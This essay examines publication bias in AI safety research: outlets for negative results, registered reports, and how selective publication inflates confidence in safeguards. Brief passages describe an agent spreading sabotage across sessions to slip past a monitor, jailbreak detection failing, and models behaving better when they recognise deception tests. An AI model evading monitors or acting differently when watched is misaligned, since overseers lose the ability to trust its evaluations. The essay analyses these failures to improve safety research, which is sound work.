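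Little of this work concerns safety. One of the 14 papers in the *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025) is clearly about safety. It tests how robust language models are as judges of whether other models' outputs are safe. None of the 16 Insights papers from that year has a title about safety in the narrow sense, though one is about whether common bias metrics capture real harms. One paper in 30 is not surprisingly low, since safety papers made up 6.1% of acceptances at the three big conferences in 2025, which would be about two papers in 30.

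### Failures reported by AI systems

An AI system wrote what is probably the best-known paper ICBINB has reviewed. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to ICBINB in 2025, with permission from ICLR and the organisers. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which.

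One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because researchers hadn't settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human-written ones. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) points out that the organisers skipped their final assessment and could in theory have overruled the reviewers.

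The paper reported that its own method failed. Adding a term to a network's training did not help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. Three reviewers recommended this candid paper even though nobody relied on the method, and failures of that kind fare worst under the NeurIPS criteria.

But ICBINB accepted 70% of submissions that year, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. At that rate, three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances, so The AI Scientist did worse than average. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and judged that none was good enough for ICLR's main track. Machine learning professor Jakob Macke told the Science Media Center Germany that not all scientists regard such a workshop acceptance as a real peer-reviewed publication, DW reports.

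Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research carried out by AI systems, was more selective, accepting 48 of 254 valid submissions (19%). One was a safety paper about a failed idea, and *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how an AI system produced it. The idea was to detect jailbreaks through semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. A jailbreak was supposed to create an internal conflict and make the answers inconsistent.

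Early experiments showed that the jailbreak detector didn't work, so the system switched to investigating why. It found that well-aligned models refuse jailbreaks in nearly identical words. The detector treats consistent responses as a sign of a harmless request, so it performs worse on better-aligned models. The paper was a borderline accept. Explaining the failure probably mattered a lot, because otherwise the paper would only have reported another detector that didn't work.

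### A journal that doesn't require novelty

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that reviews papers year-round on OpenReview. An action editor, whose job resembles an area chair's, decides on each paper using two questions from TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*. The more important is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. The other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper communicates them clearly.

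TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". It tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't beat the state of the art. If reviewers aren't sure whether anybody will be interested in a paper, they should assume somebody will. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a paper that meets both of the journal's acceptance criteria should be accepted even if its contribution is modest.

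Under the first question, a reported failure can support a paper's claims. If reviewers find that the claims go beyond the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claims. For example, a paper on the filter that stops 90% of attacks in short conversations and 35% in long ones could claim only that the filter protects short conversations, and the failed test would support that limit. A narrower claim makes the paper less significant, which may get it rejected at a conference, but TMLR requires only that the claim interest someone.

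At TMLR, a team that claimed to protect all conversations without testing long ones would have to run the test or withdraw the claim. The team could still avoid finding failures by claiming only what it had tested. TMLR therefore removes much of the penalty for reporting failures but gives authors no incentive to look for them.

The team with the unexplained training failure would also do better at TMLR than under the NeurIPS criteria. It would need careful experiments and a convincing case that other researchers could learn something, for example because they were likely to try the same idea. These are only written rules, though, and those at NeurIPS and ICML are also lenient toward candid authors. Nobody appears to have checked whether TMLR's reviewers follow their rules more closely than reviewers at those conferences do.

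TMLR also lets authors correct a paper after publication, which is hard to do at machine learning conferences. Authors may ask to revise a published paper, and any significant change goes into a section headed "Post-Publication Changes". If they later discover that a safety filter they proposed fails in long conversations, they can say so in the paper that people are already reading. However, rejected submissions stay public on OpenReview, and authors who resubmit to TMLR must link to the earlier rejection.

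Authors can reach a conference audience through the journal-to-conference route. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 journal papers to present in December, 64 of them from TMLR. Some are safety-related, including a method for detecting poisoned training data and a study of how researchers identify circuits inside models. To qualify, a TMLR paper needs a certification. Editors and reviewers either recommend it as suitable for the conference or give it a Featured or Outstanding certificate, which rewards significance. So a paper about a failure that TMLR accepted without judging its importance can still be judged on importance before it reaches the conference.

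### The Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018. The first participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the exercise. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) explains that reproduction studies get little credit under the field's usual standard of novelty, so the organisers kept looking for ways to make them worth the effort.

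Reports from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge first appeared in *ReScience*, a journal for reproducibility studies, and moved to TMLR in 2023. The challenge got its own conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. The organisers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

To enter the track, a study must first pass TMLR's full review, after which the challenge's committee briefly checks that it fits the programme. This rules out much of what students used to produce. TMLR says it could reject a class report that only re-runs a paper's experiments, and contrasts this with a systematic study that tests how far a method generalises and draws practical lessons. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors present their work at the conference, but their papers appear in TMLR rather than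 the NeurIPS proceedings.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists the 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December. Four concern interpretability, and another re-examines a defence meant to stop malicious edits to photographs of faces. Two papers study the same interpretability method, and two others study the same fairness method. The Best Paper Award went to an audit that used AI agents to inspect the code of NeurIPS 2025 papers. One of two Outstanding Paper Awards went to the critique of min-p.

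Almost all of the 16 papers re-test other people's work, and the rules make this likely. The track covers only published claims, so a team can't use it to report the failure of an unpublished method. A team could re-test its own published method, but it would need new experiments because TMLR doesn't accept results that the team has already published elsewhere.

### Authors revisiting their own papers

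In 2019 a group of researchers started ML Retrospectives, a website where authors could write honestly about past papers, but only their own. Co-founder Ryan Lowe explains the idea in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives* with an awkward example from 2017. Lowe had co-written a paper about ADEM, a neural network that automatically graded dialogue systems' replies, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL.

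The paper disclosed that ADEM tended to favour short replies, and described an attempt to fix this. It didn't mention that Lowe had also tried ADEM on data from another project, where it performed badly. At the time, Lowe attributed this to how those data had been collected. Over the next year, other researchers told Lowe that ADEM didn't work well on their data either, and a student found that it failed simple checks. Lowe freely admitted the weaknesses in conversation but didn't want to revise the paper without rigorous new tests.

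This is a rare first-hand account of a hidden failure in an author's own method. The conference gave the paper a prize, and users who had already spent time on it discovered the problem. Lowe didn't set out to deceive anyone, but accepting a possible innocent explanation for the bad result took less work than checking it.

The website had no formal peer review, though authors could submit their retrospectives to a NeurIPS workshop. Retrospectives are also not an option for a team whose method was never published. Lowe could write one because ADEM had been a success.

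### A journal for alignment research

*Alignment Journal* may soon offer an alternative to alignment researchers who dislike conference reviewing. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in 2026 with philanthropic funding secured for its first year. They planned to pay and name reviewers, who would write a summary of each paper's value. They also planned to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. They expected to open for submissions in April at the earliest.

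This would address the complaints about slow and inexpert reviewing but do little for most of the failures discussed so far, because the editors wanted to begin with foundational and mostly theoretical research. They didn't yet plan to support replications of experiments, partly to keep the journal's initial scope narrow. One organiser also thought that replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences.

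Another reader asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their design, before the results were known. The reply was that this would probably be a low priority, because conceptual work is less exposed to publication bias than fields like experimental psychology. That is plausible for the theory the journal wanted to start with, since a proof is either valid or not and reviewers have no disappointing measurement to react to. The argument would be much less convincing if the journal later expanded to tests of safeguards. An editorial board makes the final decisions and could change the scope.

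### Accepting a paper before the results exist

The suggestion that the editors turned down is known as a registered report. If a team wanted to publish a test of its safety filter this way, it would go through five steps:

1. The team writes down its question, methods and planned analysis, including who will attack the filter, for how long, and what success rate will count as a failure.
2. Reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes, such as longer conversations.
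3. The editor promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the team follows the plan.
4. The team runs the experiments.
5. Reviewers check that the team kept to the plan and that its conclusions follow from the results. The team can add analyses it didn't plan if it labels them as such.

In the earlier model of disclosure, authors hide a failure when reporting it would lower their chance of acceptance. Here the editor decides before anyone knows whether there is a failure, so authors gain nothing by hiding one. Reviewers also see the design while there is still time to improve it. If the team leaves out the test most likely to expose a failure, reviewers can ask for it without knowing the result. Mahoney's experiment suggests that reviewing without results would help, since reviewers were much kinder to the paper without results than to the one with unwelcome results.

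The best-known evidence on registered reports comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

If publication bias alone had caused the gap, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to reach print as a null one. That seems too extreme, so other causes probably contributed. In an ordinary paper, researchers can try several analyses and report the one that worked, or rewrite the hypothesis after seeing the data. Psychologists may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. More than half of the 71 registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original result. But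 even among the others, only half found support for the hypothesis.

The 52-point gap therefore doesn't measure publication bias in psychology, let alone in AI safety. It does show that a literature looks very different when journals guarantee publication before authors see the data.

NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where authors submitted proposals without results. If reviewers accepted a proposal, its authors could run the experiments and publish the outcome. The main tracks still judge papers after the experiments are done.

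### A registry for safety experiments

Aaron Scher considered preregistering AI safety experiments in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to a registry, ideally linked to a journal that guaranteed publication. Others could see what people had already tried. Automated researchers might eventually use thousands of small negative results, more than any person would have time to read, to forecast how AI systems will behave.

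Scher listed more problems with the registry than benefits. A failed project is almost no evidence against an idea if the team was incompetent, so somebody would have to check the quality of the work, and the people best able to do that have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some of their experiments private. Listing dangerous projects would advertise them, while leaving them out could create conspicuous gaps that point a novice towards them. Scher admitted that this last argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

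Scher concluded that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea, given its cost and its chance of working. Cheaper options included public support from respected researchers and small grants for writing up negative results.

Grants look promising. In the earlier example, a researcher wrote a blog post instead of a paper because the paper would have taken six weeks to write and a 25% chance of acceptance was worth only five weeks of work. A grant worth slightly more than one week's work would have made the paper worth writing. Systems like The AI Scientist could also shorten the writing time, though TMLR warns that papers with little or no human involvement are currently unlikely to meet its second criterion.

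### Does preregistration suit exploratory research?

The common objection to registered reports is that much research doesn't begin with a hypothesis. An interpretability researcher may spend weeks looking through a model's activations before knowing what question to ask. One of the *Alignment Journal* organisers argued that compulsory preregistration is very cumbersome for exploratory science and feasible only for something like a late-stage medical trial or a decisive experiment on a big disputed question. The organiser added that a single journal can't require it, because authors would publish elsewhere.

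The objection seems right for most early safety research. The delay makes it stronger, because researchers who already find conference reviewing too slow would have to wait for a decision before starting their experiments. Machine learning experiments are also cheap compared with medical trials, so a team could secretly run the whole study, see that it worked and then register it as a plan.

The final test of a safeguard is much more like a medical trial. By then the team has a finished filter and a definite question, whether the filter withstands a determined attacker, and companies may rely on the answer. The team could explore freely while building the filter and register only the final test.

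A plan couldn't list every attack in advance, because a good attacker has to improvise, but it could fix the conditions. For example, the team could give three outsiders 40 hours each and full knowledge of how the filter works, and promise to report the success rate of each one's best attack. The attackers could still adapt, but the team couldn't stop the test at a convenient moment. Using outsiders would also make it harder for the team to run the study in secret first.

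Voluntary registration keeps authors from going elsewhere only if it offers them something. In the earlier example, a team that hid any failure had a 35% chance of acceptance if its filter passed and a 29% chance if the filter failed, which averages 32% if both outcomes were equally likely. Such a team would choose a registered report only if reviewers accepted more than about a third of plans or if it valued an early decision. An early decision may be very valuable, because a team whose plan is rejected can change the experiment before running it.

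### Do separate outlets reward failures or set them apart?

The existing outlets offer the most prestige for failures of methods that are already in print:

| Outlet | Open to the failure of a new, unpublished method? | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| ICBINB | Yes, even in two pages | Workshop paper |
| Insights | Yes, especially with a possible explanation | Short workshop paper |
| TMLR | Yes, if some readers would be interested | Journal paper, sometimes presented at a conference |
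| Reproducibility Challenge | No, it covers published claims | TMLR paper presented at NeurIPS |
| ML Retrospectives | No, it covers authors' published papers | Web page, possibly a workshop paper |
| *Alignment Journal* | Probably not under its initial scope | Journal paper |

TMLR is the best option for a team whose new safeguard didn't work, since it is the only venue in the table that offers such a team more than a workshop paper. A workshop paper does create a public record, and ICBINB lets authors keep theirs out of the formal proceedings so that they can submit a fuller version to a main track later. But a workshop paper is unlikely to count for much with an employer, and a main-track reviewer who knows about these workshops can easily justify rejecting a paper about a failure by suggesting that it go to one.

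Separate outlets can gain status over time. The Reproducibility Challenge went from a small experiment to an official NeurIPS track in eight years. This took repeated efforts by its organisers, and its papers still don't count as NeurIPS publications. It also helped that re-testing someone else's paper is a recognisable kind of project with a finished product. Failed new methods are harder to gather in one place because they have little in common besides having failed.

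None of these outlets solves the problem for a paper that is mostly positive. The filter's inventors could present the 90% result at a conference and the 35% result at a workshop, which would give them two publications and avoid an argument with the conference's reviewers. Each paper could report its own result accurately, but a company that read only the conference paper would not know that the filter fails in long conversations. Having a separate place to publish failures also makes it easier for authors to justify leaving them out of the main paper.

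The Insights organisers have a plan that could reduce this risk. In 2026 they invited researchers with accepted papers to nominate the work that first reported the positive result, so that both sides could discuss the failure together. A conference could similarly link each paper in its proceedings to later reports of where the method fails, including those by the same authors.

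## What selective publication does to the safety literature

When researchers report failures only in workshops or blogs, or not at all, people who read only the main conference proceedings see mostly successes. They will overrate the safeguards they read about, even if every published paper is honest.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose researchers test 100 new safeguards, of which 10 work. Their tests pass 80% of the safeguards that work and 10% of those that don't.

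| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 8 | 2 |
| Doesn't work | 9 | 81 |
| Total | 17 | 83 |

If only successes are published, readers see 17 papers, 8 of them correct, and none of the 83 failures. A published safeguard therefore has a 47% chance of working, even though no team misreported its results.

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used this kind of reasoning to argue that a finding is less likely to be true when few of the ideas a field tests are true and when many teams pursue the same result. If ten teams independently test a useless method, and each has a 10% chance of a false success, the chance that at least one reports success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one team succeeds and the others drop the idea without publishing, readers see only the encouraging paper.

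If ten teams tested each of the 100 safeguards, nearly all of the 10 that work would have at least one success to publish, but so would about 59 of the 90 that don't. Only about 15% of the safeguards with a published success would work.

### What the missing failures would tell a reader

Publishing the 83 failures would not make the 17 successes any more reliable. It would tell readers how reliable they are. Someone who sees only 17 successes can't tell whether researchers tried 20 ideas or 1,000. Someone who sees all 100 results knows that 17% passed and, given the tests' error rates, can work out the share *p* that really work:

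$$0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.17 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.1$$

Readers learn even more from a failure when someone else has reported the same safeguard as a success. A new safeguard starts with a 10% chance of working. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that it works by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

| Published tests of one safeguard | Chance that it works |
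|---|---|
| One success | 47% |
| One success, one failure | 16% |
| One success, two failures | 4% |
| Two successes | 88% |

In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show that replication makes a published finding more likely to be true. The last row illustrates this. But it works only if failed replications are published too. Otherwise, two published successes may come from a much longer series of attempts.

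*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a research community whose confidence in a claim shifts with each published result. In the model, false claims often become accepted as fact unless a large enough share of negative results is published, though not every negative result needs to be.

With the numbers used here, 10 out of 100 tests of a useless safeguard succeed and 90 fail. It takes about 1.4 failures to cancel one success, so publishing 14 of the failures, or about 15%, would cancel all 10 successes. If authors publish fewer, a reader who takes the literature at face value will become more confident in the useless safeguard as the evidence accumulates.

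Nissen and colleagues also find that true and false claims would be easier to tell apart if negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance. The NeurIPS Negative Results type is somewhat similar, because it is meant for results that contradict a popular belief.

### Which assumptions matter

The share of published successes that are right depends very little on how well the tests detect working safeguards, and much more on how many safeguards work. If the tests detected all 10 working safeguards, still only 53% of the published successes would be right. If 50 of the 100 safeguards worked instead of 10, 89% would be right.

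The share of published successes that are false also depends heavily on the rate of false passes. *Creating falseness*, an article on statistical evidence, does the same calculation with a 5% rate and finds that 36% of positive findings would be untrue, compared with 53% at the 10% rate used here. In safety the rate may be far above 10%, since critics at least partly broke 32 of 34 published defences that had mostly done well in their authors' own tests. If the tests passed half of all useless safeguards, 53 successes would be published and only 8 of them would be right.

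The calculation also treats each test as independent. If ten teams use the same weak attack, a useless filter that survives it once will probably survive it ten times. The second success in the table would then add little evidence beyond the first.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to Ioannidis's essay under the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they call his mathematical argument partly circular, because the model doesn't let any study provide strong evidence. The simple calculation here has a similar fault. It treats a bare pass and an overwhelming success as the same, although a filter that survives weeks of skilled attack deserves more confidence than 47%.

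Pfeiffer, Rand and Dreber (2009), in *Decision-Making in Research Tasks with Sequential Testing*, point out that the basic model also simplifies by testing each hypothesis once and separately. Real researchers choose their next test based on the result of the last one. A careful team that gets a surprising success will repeat the experiment before writing it up, which should remove some of the false passes.

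### The nearest measurements

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics, usually with the aim of solving them faster than standard numerical methods can. They found 82 articles that compared machine learning with a standard method. In 76 of them (93%), the researchers claimed that machine learning did better, and in four they reported that it did worse.

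Of the 76 claims, 60 (79%) rested on a weak baseline, which made the standard method look slower than it needed to be. Some researchers compared a quick, rough solution from a neural network with a slow, highly accurate one from a standard solver, though the solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient standard method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison for ten articles with a stronger baseline, and the standard method performed better in seven.

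McGreivy and Hakim also studied what researchers leave out. Specialists already know that standard methods are faster than one popular technique, the physics-informed neural network, on ordinary problems of this kind. They compared a random sample of 60 articles that used the technique with the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method. Of those 76, 80% reported relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 8% of the random sample. Only 12% of the sample reported either one anywhere in the article.

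That is unusually direct evidence that researchers left out a comparison they expected to lose. Some researchers may have had goals other than speed, which would explain part of the gap. McGreivy and Hakim say their evidence suggests biased reporting but doesn't prove it, and they studied only fluid-related equations.

Research outside machine learning shows a similar excess of successes. Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, classified 2,434 papers from all disciplines by whether they supported the hypothesis they tested. Support was more common in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports that a 2012 study by Fanelli of 4,656 papers found that the share reporting support rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. The number of negative results didn't fall, only their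 share.

Good hypotheses alone could hardly produce 86% support. If tests detect 80% of real effects, a field whose hypotheses were all true would find support only 80% of the time. But the 2010 study counted partial support as positive, which makes a high share easier to reach. Psychology's registered reports found support 44% of the time, which suggests how much lower the figure can be.

For safety methods, re-tests of published defences roughly match McGreivy and Hakim's second figure, the share of claimed successes that don't hold up. The defences held up even less often than the equation solvers, but most weren't chosen at random, and all were meant to stop attackers. Navaie's ten alignment papers are too few to estimate the first figure, the share of papers that claim success. A fuller count could start with the 457 papers on alignment training at the three large conferences and record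 whether each one claims to beat an existing method, whether the comparison was fair, and whether anyone tried to make the new method fail.

### Why the errors matter more in safety

A company that adopts an overrated monitor may never notice, because a monitor that misses all sabotage produces the same empty log as a good monitor when no sabotage occurs. By contrast, an engineer using an overrated equation solver will probably notice that it is slow.

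Companies often respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding others. Suppose a company picks three of the 17 published safeguards at random and believes that each is 90% likely to work. It will put the chance that all three are useless at one in 1,000. Since nine of the 17 are useless, the true chance is (9/17) × (8/16) × (7/15), or about one in eight. The company underestimates the risk more than a hundredfold because its errors about the individual safeguards compound.

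Even a complete record of average results could mislead the company. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example catches everything except sabotage spread over several sessions. If that kind of sabotage makes up 1% of the test cases, the monitor scores 99%, but an agent that learns to spread out its sabotage will get past it every time.

Rare failures also matter when nobody is looking for them. A filter that makes no mistakes in 1,000 tests could still fail up to about 0.3% of the time, at 95% confidence. Over ten million conversations, that would be 30,000 failures. An author who reports every experiment but gives only the average, or says only that a test found no failures, could still leave out the information a company needs most.

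Governments may also rely on an incomplete literature. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that policymakers depend too much on positive results because AI researchers seldom publish negative ones. As a warning, they cite a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Governments used it to support austerity, but a later attempt to replicate it found errors and missing data. The example shows how much harm an unreliable finding can do, but it is weaker evidence about missing negative results because the main problem was in the published paper.

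### AI systems that learn from the published record

Three 2026 papers raise the same concern about AI systems that propose and run research. A system that learns from a literature without failures may overrate ideas that resemble published successes and retry ideas that other people abandoned without publishing the failure.

Only one of the three presents new measurements. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle behind each paper, asked language models to propose hypotheses about it, and checked how often the models proposed that an expected effect would be absent.

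The human authors proposed an absence in only 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, no model did. Systems that could search the web also rarely proposed one.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this habit from a literature with too few null results, but their study doesn't establish the cause. The human authors may also have known preliminary results that the models lacked. Another possible explanation is that companies train models to please people, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more absences.

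They also examined about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that state a null result had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. When a model polished abstracts, it didn't remove these statements, so editing alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Researchers may have changed the questions they asked, with or without AI.

None of this directly covers machine learning. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, where most of the field posts its preprints, partly because computing papers rarely take the form of a hypothesis test. A model could also be poor at predicting that a drug will have no effect but good at predicting that an attacker will break a filter.

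In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. Chauhan estimates the gap in psychology at 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. For the 17 published safeguards, it would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

Chauhan then argues that AI systems widen the gap at three stages, by retrieving mostly positive papers, summarising them too confidently and scoring the resulting ideas too generously. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together multiply the distortion by 2.18. These values are choices based on related research, not measurements of a working system. Chauhan shows that smaller multipliers still produce amplification, but this follows from the definition, which sets every multiplier to at least one. A system that deliberately searched for failures could have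 a multiplier below one.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* is also an argument, and it acknowledges having no empirical validation. Its most useful point is that a language model can search thousands of failure reports quickly, so even dull ones may now be worth recording. Researchers once had little reason to publish every failure, because finding the relevant one could take longer than repeating the experiment. The paper cites a 2025 study in which training a language model on failed chemical reactions improved its predictions. This is evidence that records of failure can help a model, though the study did not test this in safety research.

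The same speed could help correct the literature. If AI systems independently re-tested all 17 published safeguards, about seven would pass again, and 88% of those would work. The correction depends on somebody paying for the re-tests and publishing the ten or so failures.

### Do shared benchmarks correct the errors?

On a more optimistic view, unpublished failures do limited damage in machine learning because researchers constantly re-run each other's methods on the same tests. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends these tests in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which anyone can score a model. When researchers built new datasets, the models mostly kept their order, even though years of tuning to the same questions should in theory have ruined the popular benchmarks.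 For example, the main models of the ImageNet era ranked the same way on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as different as possible from the image benchmark ImageNet.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* supports this with data from more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could repeatedly check their scores on one set of data, but a separate set, used once, decided the winners. The paper compared the rankings from the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning success that depends on the particular test data.

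In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho argues that when researchers share their data, code and a common challenge, others can test and improve a method almost immediately. Under those conditions, researchers would soon abandon an image classifier that worked only for its inventors, even if nobody wrote a paper about its failure.

The research on fluid equations fits this view better than it first seems to. McGreivy and Hakim blame the weak baselines partly on a lack of benchmarking, and they recommend shared challenge problems. Shared tests have worked in safety too. *AxBench* gave interpretability researchers a common test for steering models, and sparse autoencoders did poorly on it. Critics were also able to break many of the published defences because they could run them.

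Many safety claims have no stable, agreed benchmark, however, so researchers can choose which tests to report, and the problem of the ten teams returns. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the choice of tasks strongly affects which method appears best. If a useless filter has a 10% chance of looking good on each of ten unrelated tests, its inventors have a 65% chance of finding at least one success to report, the same as ten teams with one test each.

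Safeguards also have to do well on several measures at once. A filter should stop attacks, let harmless requests through and not cost too much. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows why this could weaken the protection Hardt describes. One explanation for why benchmarks last is that researchers respond mainly to clear new records, so most submissions reveal little about the hidden test data. With several measures, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting of those measures, and each one reveals a little more about the data.

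With a fixed number of measures, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of measures reaches roughly that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Ignoring constants, the logarithm of 10,000 submissions is about 9 and the square root is 100.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten measures. When the feedback gave a separate score for each measure, their attack produced a false winner 95.2% of the time, compared with 48.5% when it gave a single combined score. A false winner is a system that came first on the reused questions but not on held-back ones. Allouah and Duchi were deliberately trying to fool the benchmarks, using thousands of submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

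Many safety decisions depend on a method's absolute performance, which even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show. Hardt emphasises that rankings carry over to new data much better than absolute scores do. Suppose two filters stop 90% and 80% of attacks on a benchmark, but 40% and 30% of new ones. The benchmark ranks them correctly, but a company that expected the first filter to stop 90% of new attacks would find that 60% got through.

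Some models recognise when someone is testing them for deception and behave better. A benchmark could then rank the model that is best at spotting tests as the safest. Other researchers who ran the same questions on the same models could get the same wrong ranking.
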